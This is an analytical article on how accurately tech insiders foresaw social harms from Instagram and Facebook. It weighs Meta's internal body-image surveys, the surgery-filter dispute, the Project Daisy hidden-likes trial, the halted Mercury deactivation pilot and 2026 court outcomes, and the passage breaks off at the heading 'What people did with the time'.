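# How well insiders predicted the social harms of social media, smartphones and video games

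## Who the insiders were and how their predictions can be checked

People who work for technology companies have often warned that a product would harm its users or society. Staff at social media companies have written warnings about depression, addiction, political anger and the sexual exploitation of children, and people in the smartphone and video game industries have also raised concerns. Many of the warnings stayed inside the company at first, but leaks and lawsuits since 2021 have brought out a good number of them, together with internal studies of users and executives' public reassurances from the same years.

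It is now possible to ask how well these people predicted what happened. The answer matters beyond the history of social media because companies are releasing chatbots that people use for friendship and advice, and anyone who assesses such a product before release has to decide how far to trust the people who built it. The question is hard to answer because most of the famous documents are not forecasts, and many of the harms are ones that no single user could notice and report. The documents that reached the public are also a skewed sample of what insiders wrote, and there is no good way to tell how skewed.

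### What counts as a prediction

An insider here is a current or former employee, executive, founder or commissioned researcher of the company or industry that makes the product. This definition excludes the academics, journalists and campaigners who gave many of the same warnings, sometimes sooner. In 2012, Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, wrote a book on the dangers of Facebook. He says in ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) that his side has been making the case for 15 years. An insider who repeats in 2017 what outsiders were saying in 2012 may well be right, but not mainly because of inside knowledge.

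Insiders' statements also differ in how much foresight they took. A launch forecast is a prediction, made before a product or feature is released, of what it will do to people. The public record holds few of these. An internal measurement is a company's own study of harm from a product already in use. Nearly all the best-known documents are internal measurements, including the Instagram research that made headlines in 2021. They recorded harm, or users' own reports of harm, years after launch, so they are not strictly predictions and can only be scored more loosely, by whether outside evidence later confirmed or contradicted them. Public warnings by former staff fall between the two, since they tend to mix a memory of what the speaker saw at work with a forecast about society. The dates of these warnings matter a great deal, because a designer who in 2017 regrets a feature from 2009 has had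 eight years to watch it in use.

Reassurances are also predictions, so a fair assessment has to check them as well as the warnings. After a jury found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in March 2026, the company said that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", the ABA Journal reported. That is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it, as with a warning.

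Someone who says that an app will not make teenagers unhappy can be honest and still turn out to be wrong. When executives describe what their own company does, however, they can check the statement against the company's systems on the day they make it. Meta's public statements about how Facebook handled personal data were of this second kind. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge found that Meta had intentionally deceived users with them and ordered it to pay $25 billion, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). Meta says it will win on appeal.

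### Four questions for every case

A prediction can be right about some things and wrong about others, including the mechanism, the direction, the size and the people affected. Suppose a designer warns that videos which start by themselves will make teenagers sleep an hour less a night, because nothing prompts them to stop. A later experiment finds that people sleep ten minutes longer with the feature switched off, and that adults gain as much as teenagers. The designer was right about the direction (less sleep) and probably about the mechanism (no prompt to stop), but overestimated the size by a factor of six and was too narrow in naming only teenagers.

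Many real warnings include no estimate of the harm's size. A memo that only calls a feature "harmful" can't be scored on how harmful the feature turned out to be. "Unresolved" is an allowed answer to any of the four questions, and often the only defensible one. A warning counts as a false alarm only if researchers later looked properly for the harm and did not find it. If nobody has studied the harm, the matter is unresolved. A missed harm is one that occurred and that no known insider warning predicted, though an undiscovered warning may still be in a company's files.

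### How anyone would know

How conclusively a prediction can be checked depends mostly on the kind of harm. A direct harm is a harmful event that a person can report, such as a sexual message from a stranger to a 13-year-old. Surveys can count such events, even if people forget some and misdescribe others. A diffuse harm is a gradual change in mood, habits or attitudes. A 14-year-old girl who feels a little worse about her body than she did at 12 can't tell whether Instagram or getting older caused the change, so researchers can tie this kind of harm to a product only by comparing groups.

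The easiest comparison to make is a correlation, a tendency of two things to go together. If teenagers who spend five hours a day on an app are sadder than those who spend one, the app may be making them sad, sad teenagers may be using their phones more, or trouble at home may be causing both. A randomized trial can separate these explanations because it assigns people to conditions by chance. Researchers could toss a coin for each of 2,000 users and pay those who get heads to stay off the app for a month. Any later difference in mood between the two groups that is too large to be chance comes from the month off. The trial doesn't show what would happen over five years, or if a whole school stopped at once.

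Researchers usually give the size of such a difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. If happiness scores average 60 out of 100 with an SD of 20, an effect of 0.1 SD is two points. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Effects this small are easy to miss, because a simple trial needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

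Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. If one user in 20 loses a full SD and nobody else changes, the average falls by 0.05 SD. An executive who says the typical user is fine and a researcher who says some users suffer badly could then both be correct, which is why it makes sense to ask separately who is affected and how large the effect is.

### Where the record comes from

Most of the documents come from Meta, which was called Facebook until late 2021. That year Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave a large cache of internal documents to journalists, regulators and Congress. A Harvard team later turned them into a searchable archive. The team's *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes the methods and findings of 19 internal studies. In November 2023 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, presented survey results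 to the Senate on the bad experiences that teenagers reported on Instagram, where he had worked.

Lawsuits supplied much of the rest, because courts can make a company hand over its files. Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, and school districts around the country sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. In November 2025 the districts' lawyers filed the 235-page *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). They were trying to persuade a judge that enough facts were in dispute to hold a trial, and they picked their quotations accordingly. They gave about twelve pages to Meta's knowledge of harms, seven to TikTok's, six to Snap's and three to YouTube's. These page counts don't rank the companies by how much they knew, since they may as easily reflect how much each company studied its users or wrote down.

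Researchers at New York University's Stern School of Business have catalogued 31 internal Meta studies, and their catalogue is a convenient starting point for seeing what the company measured. Nine of the studies come from the school districts' brief, so what readers can learn about those nine depends heavily on what the plaintiffs' lawyers chose to describe. The catalogue also covers only a fraction of Meta's research. The company says it has approved nearly 180 studies of safety and well-being since 2022 on its virtual reality products alone. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, does not contest that number in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, his written answers to a Senate committee after a 2025 hearing. He says that he and five fellow whistleblowers carried out many of those studies.

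### Selective disclosure

Meta regularly replies that its critics take quotations out of context. A spokesperson said in Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to* (2025) that the allegations in the brief "rely on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) that "the full record" would show a decade of listening to parents and making real changes. A company would say this whether or not it was true, but quotes selected to support a case may indeed be unrepresentative.

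Leaks and lawsuits are more likely to reveal documents that show harm than documents that don't, a bias called selective disclosure. Few people will risk a career to make public a study that found nothing, and hardly anyone sues over a harm that didn't happen. Suppose insiders write 100 warnings, of which 40 turn out right and 60 wrong, and each right warning has a 50% chance of leaking while each wrong one has a 10% chance. On average, the public would see 20 right warnings and 6 wrong ones, so 77% of the warnings it saw would be right, compared with 40% of all those written.

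The gap depends only on the ratio between the two leak probabilities, here 5 to 1. The true odds of a warning being right are 40 to 60, and multiplying by five gives 200 to 60, the same as the 20 to 6 that the public sees. Halve both probabilities and the public still sees 77%. This means that an observer who sees 77% cannot work back to the truth without knowing the ratio:

| Right warnings leak, compared with wrong ones | True share of right warnings when the public sees 77% |
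|---|---|
| equally often | 77% |
| 5 times as often | 40% |
| 10 times as often | 25% |

Nobody knows the ratio for Meta or any other technology company, so an overall hit rate for public insider warnings means very little. This is less of a problem for individual cases. If a leaked memo described a mechanism and a later trial found that mechanism at work, the memo was right regardless of how it became public.

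This problem affects reassurances less because executives give them publicly, whether or not they turn out to be right. Comparing leaked warnings with public reassurances therefore makes the people who warned look more accurate than they were.

### Research that lawyers stopped or changed

The company's files may also understate harm. Sattizahn, who spent more than six years at Meta, says that company lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. He says they told him that some studies or methods were too "risky" because of what the company would then know, and that he could not analyze certain data in ways that might make products look harmful. After the Haugen disclosures, he says, lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published. If his experience was typical, some harms were never measured, and some findings were softened before they reached the files.

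Meta rejects this account. Its spokespeople have said that lawyers never edit results, that the company has no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that the whistleblowers' disclosures were "stitched together" to fit a false story. Sattizahn answers that nobody alleged a blanket ban, and that the number of approved studies means little if their design kept them from finding evidence of harm.

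Some documents support his view. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025), Judge Yvonne Williams described four internal documents from November 2022 to July 2023 in which Meta researchers passed on lawyers' advice to "remove", "block" or "limit" research about teenagers. Two of the documents concerned findings on teenagers' developmental vulnerability, which government investigators might have used. Meta did not dispute the truth of the messages. Williams held that the company could not keep them confidential, because there was probable cause to believe it had sought the advice to obscure its liability. She added that she was not being asked to decide whether it had in fact done so.

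Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That could be true even if lawyers prevented or reworded some findings. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California declined to apply the same exception to certain Meta documents about its youth research. But in July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had asked for a reversal. The next month, lawyers for the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a 2023 presentation on youth well-being that staff had changed after legal review. Messages about the edits mentioned "litigation risk" and a wish to avoid "more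 facebook files" (Daily Journal, *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns*, 2026).

Leaks favor evidence of harm and lawyers trim it, but there is no reason to expect these two distortions to cancel out. It seems reasonable to consider a document's date, because Meta's researchers probably wrote more frankly in 2019 than in 2023. The absence of a finding in the later files is therefore weak evidence that the harm was absent.

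### What the courts decided in 2026

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. The jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden that it knew adults were sexually exploiting children on its platforms. In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment services for young people (ABC News, *Court orders Meta to pay $567M to address kids' mental health online*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal in both states.

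The largest case, the states' trial against Meta, ended without a verdict. It opened on August 18, and eight days later the parties announced a settlement of up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The settlement, which needed a court's approval, includes default time limits and a night-time block for users under 18. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, but about $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments.

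These outcomes are weaker evidence about predictions than their size suggests. The Los Angeles jurors answered seven yes-or-no questions about Meta on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). One was whether the company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.", who is one person. None of the questions covered how much Instagram harms teenagers on average, or what share of them it harms. A civil jury also needs only to find a claim more likely than not, and the vote was 10 to 2. Another question was whether Meta knew, or should reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, so a juror could answer yes without believing that anyone at Meta had foreseen the danger.

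We can learn even less about cause and effect from a settlement, because no judge or jury has weighed the evidence and the amount paid reflects what each side stood to lose. Several of the other test cases ended in settlements. Meta settled with two more teenagers whose claims were due to be tried in Los Angeles that autumn, one of them after jury selection had begun, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported. Snap, the remaining defendant, settled soon afterwards, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026).

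The states' agreement may still improve the evidence. It requires Meta to share data from consenting users with a new, independent research foundation. Outside researchers could then use this data to test some of the company's claims without waiting for a leak.

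## Instagram, social comparison and body image

The best-known sentence in the leaked Meta files is the headline of a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The slide was part of several years of company research on social comparison, which means judging oneself against others, for example on looks or popularity. The researchers' theory was that people post their most flattering pictures on Instagram and the app shows everyone how many likes each picture gets, so a teenager scrolling through them keeps seeing people who look better and seem more popular than she does.

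Most of this work consists of internal measurements, but in 2019 and 2020 staff twice had to say in advance how a feature would affect users. The first feature was filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and the second was a plan to hide like counts. Both cases come closer to forecasts than the measurements do, and Meta tested hiding like counts in a large randomized trial.

### What the surveys measured

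In 2018 Meta's researchers surveyed 5,793 people in seven countries and, as a small experiment, varied the order of the questions. Some people answered questions about social comparison before rating their own well-being, while others rated their well-being first. Those who answered the comparison questions first rated their well-being lower.

The experiment is evidence that the order of the questions lowered people's ratings. It did not change how much anybody used Instagram, so it can't show that Instagram lowers well-being. The ratings might have dropped just as much if the questions had been about classmates. At most, the result supports the part of the theory that says people feel worse about their lives when they are thinking about how they compare with others.

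In a larger survey in March and April 2020, about 100,000 people in nine countries answered questions about social comparison, and the researchers matched the answers with records of what each person had seen on Instagram. People reported more negative comparison if they had seen more fashion posts, selfies, polished celebrity pictures and posts with high like counts. Heavily edited selfies and beautifying filters were also strong drivers, according to a Euronews (2021) report on the leaked study. Women and teenage girls were the most affected in nearly every country, but in India men were the most affected.

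Ordinary surveys rely on people remembering what they looked at. Matching their answers to viewing records avoids that problem, but does not by itself show whether the posts made them worry about their looks. Instagram chooses posts partly by what a user has lingered on before, so a girl who already worries about her looks may see more fashion posts as a result.

In December 2020 Meta asked 50,590 people in ten countries specifically about appearance. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, the full version of the Harvard team's paper, gives the main results, and Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, a campaign group's summary of the leaked studies, adds the figure in the last row:

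| Answer | All users | Teen girls |
|---|---|---|
| Often or always compare their looks with others' on Instagram | 33% | 48% |
| Often or always see posts that make them feel worse about their body or looks | 26% | 37% |
| Feel a lot of pressure, or extreme pressure, to look perfect on Instagram | 23% | 34% |
| Feel bad about their looks in general, apart from Instagram | 25% | 32% |

The 37% figure seems to be a fairly reliable measure of what girls report. A separate survey of 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India, reported in April 2020, also found that 37% of girls often felt worse about their appearance because of other people's posts. The researchers wrote that comparison on Instagram "causes people to feel bad about themselves", but a survey of this kind cannot establish causation. Girls were also unhappier with their looks in general, so some of the gap between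 them and other users is probably unrelated to the app. Among all users, 23% said they often or always saw posts that made them feel better about their bodies, nearly as many as the 26% who often saw posts that made them feel worse.

Meta published some of this research, so people outside the company could read the theory and some of the evidence for it a year before the leak. In 2020 its researchers Burke, Cheng and de Gant published *Social Comparison and Facebook*, which combined a survey of 38,000 Facebook users in 18 countries with data on a month of their activity. People who compared themselves more often spent more time on Facebook and saw more likes and comments on their friends' posts. One in five respondents recalled a recent post that had made them feel worse about themselves.

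### The "one in three" slide

The slide came from a survey that Meta's researchers shared internally in November 2019. It covered 22,410 Instagram users in six countries, aged 13 to over 65. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions about whether they had gone through a particular hard experience in the past 30 days, such as loneliness, money worries or trouble with body image. The six experiences were chosen at random from a list of 22, and the questions did not mention Instagram. People who answered yes to at least one then got follow-up questions about one of their problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

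The researchers therefore asked only girls who had already reported a body image problem how Instagram affected it. *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the version that Facebook released with its own comments in 2021, puts the number of these girls at fewer than 150 across all six countries, so "one in three" stands for fewer than 50 girls. Even if the girls they asked had been a random sample of girls with this problem, sampling error alone could have meant that the true share was between about 25% and 40%. They were not a random sample, and the researchers had not corrected for the kinds of people who tend to skip surveys.

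The share of all teenage girls who would say the same must be lower. For example, if half of them had a body image problem in a given month, the slide would imply about one in six.

*What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) made the company's case in public. Pratiti Raychoudhury, then the company's head of research, pointed out that the figure covered only girls who reported the problem. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram had made it better and 45.5% saw no impact. On the other 11 issues on the slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls with the problem said Instagram helped than hurt. Raychoudhury also complained that the Wall Street Journal had not made the limit on the figure explicit. The Journal's article, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), did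 describe the slide as a summary of research on girls "who experience the issues", though a reader could easily have missed those words beneath that headline.

Raychoudhury was right about who answered the survey and that it did not measure cause and effect. But the lack of causal evidence also undermines the company's own use of the numbers. If teenagers can't tell whether Instagram has worsened their body image, they can't tell whether it has eased their loneliness either, and the result on the 11 other issues is no evidence that the app helps. Comparing the issues is more useful, because the same girls' answering habits presumably affected every question. Body image was the only issue on which more of them said Instagram made things worse (about 32%) than better (about 22%). With so few respondents this is weak evidence at best, although the much larger appearance survey a year later pointed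 the same way.

The researchers' small group studies are mainly useful as a source of ideas. In one, 15 girls and young women aged 13 to 21 discussed their body image in focus groups, and the researchers concluded that Instagram made a "downward spiral" worse. Because they had deliberately recruited people with low self-esteem, the sessions could suggest how harm happens to someone who is already struggling, but could not show how common it is.

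### What dissatisfied teenagers saw

For the latest known study in the series, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then manually reviewed a sample of the posts each had seen over three months. Among the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, 10.5% of the posts were body-focused or "eating disorder adjacent", meaning that they prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types or touched on disordered eating. Among the rest, 3.3% were, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, which carried the Reuters report that made the study public in October 2025.

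That is 21 such posts in every 200, compared with about 7. The unhappier teenagers also saw about twice as much troubling material overall, including violence and risky behavior (27% of posts, compared with 13.6%).

The researchers wrote that they could not establish whether such posts made teenagers feel bad, since teenagers who already felt bad might have been seeking them out. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrics professor at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust and thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful posts. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences.

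For a girl who is already unhappy with her body, the two explanations may not differ much. According to a warning in an earlier internal update, a user who looks for eating disorder content will get more of it over time. If that is right, a teenager could start the process by searching, and the ranking system could then keep it going. The 2024 study did not measure whether the extra posts made these teenagers feel worse.

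Meta's existing filters missed 98.5% of the sensitive material that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, because it had designed them to catch posts that broke its rules, and most of this material did not. *Scary Feeds*, a test of Instagram's later Teen Accounts by the campaign group Accountable Tech, found that four of the five new accounts received recommendations for content about body image and disordered eating. Five accounts are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that it could still happen with the new protections on.

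### The dispute over surgery filters

In late 2019 Instagram offered filters, made by outside developers, that reshaped a user's nose, jaw or other features in ways that makeup could not. In October Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice president of product design, asked Adam Mosseri and other executives to support a ban. She wrote that the filters were too new to have been studied much, but that the academics and other experts the company had consulted were "nearly unanimous on the harm". According to another internal document, teenage girls were by far the main users, and the company would be "actively encouraging young girls into body dysmorphia", a disorder in which people fixate on flaws in their looks that others barely notice. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the company, quotes both passages from the transcript of the Los Angeles trial in *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past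 Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026).

Meta temporarily banned the filters, and executives then argued over whether to keep the ban. One of them, John Hegeman, objected that a blanket ban would make it harder to compete in Asian markets, including India. A memo set out two options. Meta could keep the ban, which would address the concerns about well-being but limit growth, or lift it and stop recommending the filters, which would limit growth less but leave a "notable" risk to well-being. Instagram's policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban while they gathered more data on harm to teenage girls, according to The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026). Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, warned that people would "rightly" accuse the company of putting growth over responsibility. Mosseri and Mark Zuckerberg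 preferred to lift the ban.

The Tech Oversight Project says that Meta lifted the ban, but Rolling Stone India reports that the company brought back most of the filters and still banned those it judged to promote plastic surgery. If Rolling Stone India is right, the staff lost the argument over beauty filters in general but got part of what they had asked for. Mosseri's role is also unclear. The Harvard paper, relying on press coverage of earlier court filings, lists him among the executives who supported a ban in 2019, so he may have changed his mind.

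In April 2020 Gould Stewart emailed Zuckerberg to protest, describing a teenage daughter who had been in hospital twice, partly because of body dysmorphia. Gould Stewart also made a second prediction in the email, that there would be no hard data proving that the filters caused harm "for many years, if ever". Gould Stewart repeated the criticism of Zuckerberg before a Tennessee jury in 2026, but also testified that Meta's employees generally meant well on safety, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*.

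Mosseri told the Los Angeles jury that the company had tried to be as safe as possible while censoring as little as possible, Fortune (2026) reported. His statement defends the trade-off without denying the risk. The executives had been told in the memo that a notable risk would remain, so the two sides seem to have disagreed about how much evidence a ban required and how much growth it was worth, more than about what the filters would do. Meta shut down all filters made by outside developers in January 2025, but companies drop features for many reasons, so the shutdown does not show that the warnings were right.

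Experiments from outside the company support part of the forecast. Snopes' *Facebook Knew for 1 1/2 years Instagram Is Bad for Teens* (2021) describes experiments in which adolescent girls felt worse about their bodies after viewing retouched photos, even when they knew the photos were retouched. Girls who often compared themselves with others felt even worse. Because the researchers controlled what the girls saw, these results are much better evidence of cause than Meta's surveys. But the girls looked only briefly at pictures of other people. Meta's staff worried mainly about a girl looking at an "improved" version of her own face, perhaps every day for a year, which could be more or less harmful.

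Insiders seem to have understood the problem better than how to fix it, because the same experiments count against one remedy they favored. A 2020 internal review of 85 sources on body image suggested that Instagram remind people that images are often edited, or that social media is a highlight reel. When outside researchers reminded users that posts were unrealistic, the users still felt envy and lost self-esteem.

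### Project Daisy

Project Daisy was Meta's plan to hide the like counts on other people's posts while still letting users see their own. The company hoped this would reduce negative comparison and stress about posting. According to internal documents, it also hoped to signal that it "cares about wellbeing" and improve its reputation.

There was good reason to expect some benefit, because many teenagers and young adults in earlier research had described stress over likes and said they deleted posts that got too few. But the researchers said they did not expect a large effect. This is one of the few insider predictions on record about the size of an effect.

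From November 14 to December 25, 2019, Meta gave the prototype to 12% of Instagram's monthly users around the world. It measured the effect on revenue and activity, and surveyed users with and without the prototype in the third and seventh weeks. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* reproduces many of the results. These are the averages for younger users in the seventh week, from about 2,700 people in each group, on scales of one to five:

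| Question about the past 7 days | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |

Hiding like counts led younger users to compare likes less, as the designers intended. The fall of 0.20 points is equivalent to one person in five moving down one step on the scale, or roughly 0.14 SD based on a correlation in the *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*. Older users changed about half as much. Broader social comparison barely changed, with negative comparison falling by 2% overall, according to an internal report from January 2021.

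Younger users in the trial, though, reported enjoying their feeds no more with likes hidden than with them visible, and older users reported feeling very slightly worse in the third week. Yet both groups became more likely to say that hiding likes would make Instagram better for them personally. This mismatch is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask teenagers what Instagram does to them.

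The trial may have found no average benefit for several reasons. Likes may matter less than the pictures, which did not change. Six weeks may be too short. A minority who were particularly anxious about likes could also have benefited without a detectable change in the average. But the trial was large enough to detect a change of about a tenth of a standard deviation in younger users' enjoyment of their feeds, so any average benefit over the six weeks was probably smaller.

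Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0% in the trial, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, so the true loss could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 2%. Teenagers gave about 1% fewer likes and wrote nearly 3% fewer comments.

The researchers tentatively recommended a March 2020 launch on Instagram, though they admitted that the findings did not strongly support one and that it was "a judgment call". They cited enthusiasm among policymakers, journalists and academics. They advised against a launch on Facebook, where a test in Australia had suggested that likes were not a top concern for most users. The March launch did not happen. A later document discussed blocking the project because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue.

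Instagram released hidden likes in May 2021 as an optional setting, switched off by default. The company said that some people had found hidden likes beneficial and others had found them annoying. This fits the survey results, in which users also complained that they could no longer tell which posts were popular. Because the setting was optional, unlike the version in the trial, its average effect would depend on how many people turned it on. If one user in ten did so and got the full benefit, the average fall in comparing likes would be 0.02 points instead of 0.20.

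### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Mechanism | Direction | Size | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison on Instagram makes teenage girls feel worse about their bodies | Supported | Supported for idealized photos, unresolved for the whole app | No usable estimate | Girls more than boys: supported |
| Surgery filters will harm teenage girls | Unresolved | Unresolved, but evidence on edited photos leans toward harm | Not forecast | Unresolved |
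| Hiding likes will help, though not by much | Supported | Right about comparison, no change in how people felt | Right | Larger change in younger users |

The "whole app" entry is unresolved because girls on Instagram also talk to friends and watch jokes, as well as looking at idealized photos. An experiment that shows a girl 20 retouched pictures in a row is little help in estimating the combined effect of these activities. Trials in which people give up the app can measure the net effect, but most of that evidence concerns depression and anxiety rather than body image.

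The staff who opposed the filters did not say how many girls would be harmed or how badly, so little of their prediction can be checked. Their warning may still have been a good reason for a ban. Banning cosmetic filters would have deprived users of little, and Meta could have reversed the ban at any time, so near-unanimous agreement among a panel of experts was arguably enough to justify it.

The Project Daisy prediction is easier to score because the researchers predicted a small effect before a trial that could have contradicted them. They were also predicting the effect of a modest change to a single feature, which they had already asked users about at length. Predicting how Instagram as a whole would affect a generation of girls was much harder, and nobody at the company is known to have tried before launch.

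## Depression and anxiety: Meta's deactivation pilot and later trials

Meta's surveys of Instagram users could not show whether the app made people unhappy, and Project Daisy tested only one of its features. A deactivation experiment randomly assigns some people to stop using an app for a set time. It measures the net effect of the whole app, which is closer to what parents and courts want to know.

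Meta's researchers planned a deactivation experiment and ran a pilot, but the company stopped the project. Some Meta staff later joined university researchers in a far larger trial, which is now the best test of what the pilot seemed to show. That trial included no minors, however, and researchers still disagree about what its results imply for teenagers.

### Project Mercury

Meta ran the project, code-named Mercury, with the research firm Nielsen. They planned to have a group of users deactivate their Facebook and Instagram accounts for a month, according to *Mountains of Evidence*, an article in the newsletter After Babel by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch, who helped compile the catalogue of Meta's 31 internal studies. Meta's staff described the design as "of much higher quality" than the existing research. Haidt and Rausch date the project to 2019,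 while Reuters, in a report published in Insurance Journal, dates it to 2020. The dates may differ because planning began in one year and continued into the next.

In the pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts' lawyers allege that Meta then called off further work and internally dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. At least one researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". That claim is narrower than most accounts of the pilot suggest, because it doesn't cover depression or anxiety. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

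The complaint about the media narrative is reasonable in principle. Everyone in a deactivation experiment knows whether they have quit, and people who have read for two years that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and report that they do. Drug trials address this by giving some patients a placebo, but deactivation experiments have no equivalent. Still, the problem affects every deactivation experiment, and Meta's researchers must have known about it when they designed theirs. It seems a better reason to improve the comparison group than to stop the study.

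Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said in November 2025 that the company had ended the study because its method was flawed, but reports of his statement give no details. Outsiders can't judge the method because they have only the few sentences that the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted. The Tech Oversight Project publicized another batch of unsealed company documents in January 2026, but the pilot's sample size, effect sizes and margins of error are still not public. It is also unclear how old the participants were and whom, if anyone, the researchers compared them with. If there was no comparison group, some of the improvement could have come from people signing up during a bad week and then having a more ordinary one.

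Jurors may have seen more than the public has. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* lists a halted study, presumably Mercury, that linked reduced Facebook use to lower depression and anxiety among the evidence in the March 2026 trials. A fuller account may still come out because the school districts' lawsuits continue, as the privacy group EPIC noted after Meta's settlement with the states.

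Specialists would already have known the pilot's main result. In January 2019, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reported a randomized trial in which people who left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became happier with their lives, spent more time with friends and family, and used Facebook less after the trial ended. The main loss to the public when Meta stopped Mercury was the month-long experiment, which would also have covered Instagram.

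### The trial before the 2020 election

In the autumn of 2020 Meta took part in an experiment much like the one it had abandoned. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2025) reports the results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Eight of the 27 authors were Meta researchers (Reason, 2025), but the university researchers had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

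All the participants were American adults who used the app for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly chose 27% of them to receive $150 for staying off it for six weeks. The others received $25 for staying off for the first week only. This design partly answers the objection to Mercury, because everyone had agreed to quit and took a break, though people with six weeks off may still have expected more from their break. It also means that the trial measures the effect of five extra weeks, so any lasting benefit from the first week would appear in both groups and cancel out.

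Before and after the break, participants said how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. The researchers combined the three answers into an index of emotional state. These are the improvements in standard deviations, adjusted for the fact that some people logged back in:

| Outcome | Time off Facebook | Time off Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
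| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 (could be chance) |
| Anxiety | 0.028 (could be chance) | 0.024 (could be chance) |

These changes are small. The improvement in the index would move a typical Facebook user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and a typical Instagram user slightly less. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, the improvement is equivalent to about four people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The evidence is weakest for anxiety, although the public debate is as much about anxiety as depression.

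Even the index result for Instagram is uncertain. On its own it is statistically significant, since a difference at least this large would occur only 1.6% of the time if the break had no effect (p = 0.016). But the researchers tested 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and about three would be significant by chance even if the break changed nothing. They had committed in advance to correcting for this, and the corrected figure was 0.139, well above their threshold of 0.05. They report both figures, and someone interested only in emotional state from the start could defend using the uncorrected one.

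For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 419 trials of psychological interventions, such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness, which improved well-being by 0.27 SD on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. The effects look larger in another of their comparisons. The control groups' mood was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before or after it, and quitting either app offset roughly half of that drop or more.

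A post on X called the results "shocking", while Reason magazine reported little evidence that social media hurts its users. Facebook probably made the average participant slightly less happy, and Instagram may have done so too.

### What people did with the time

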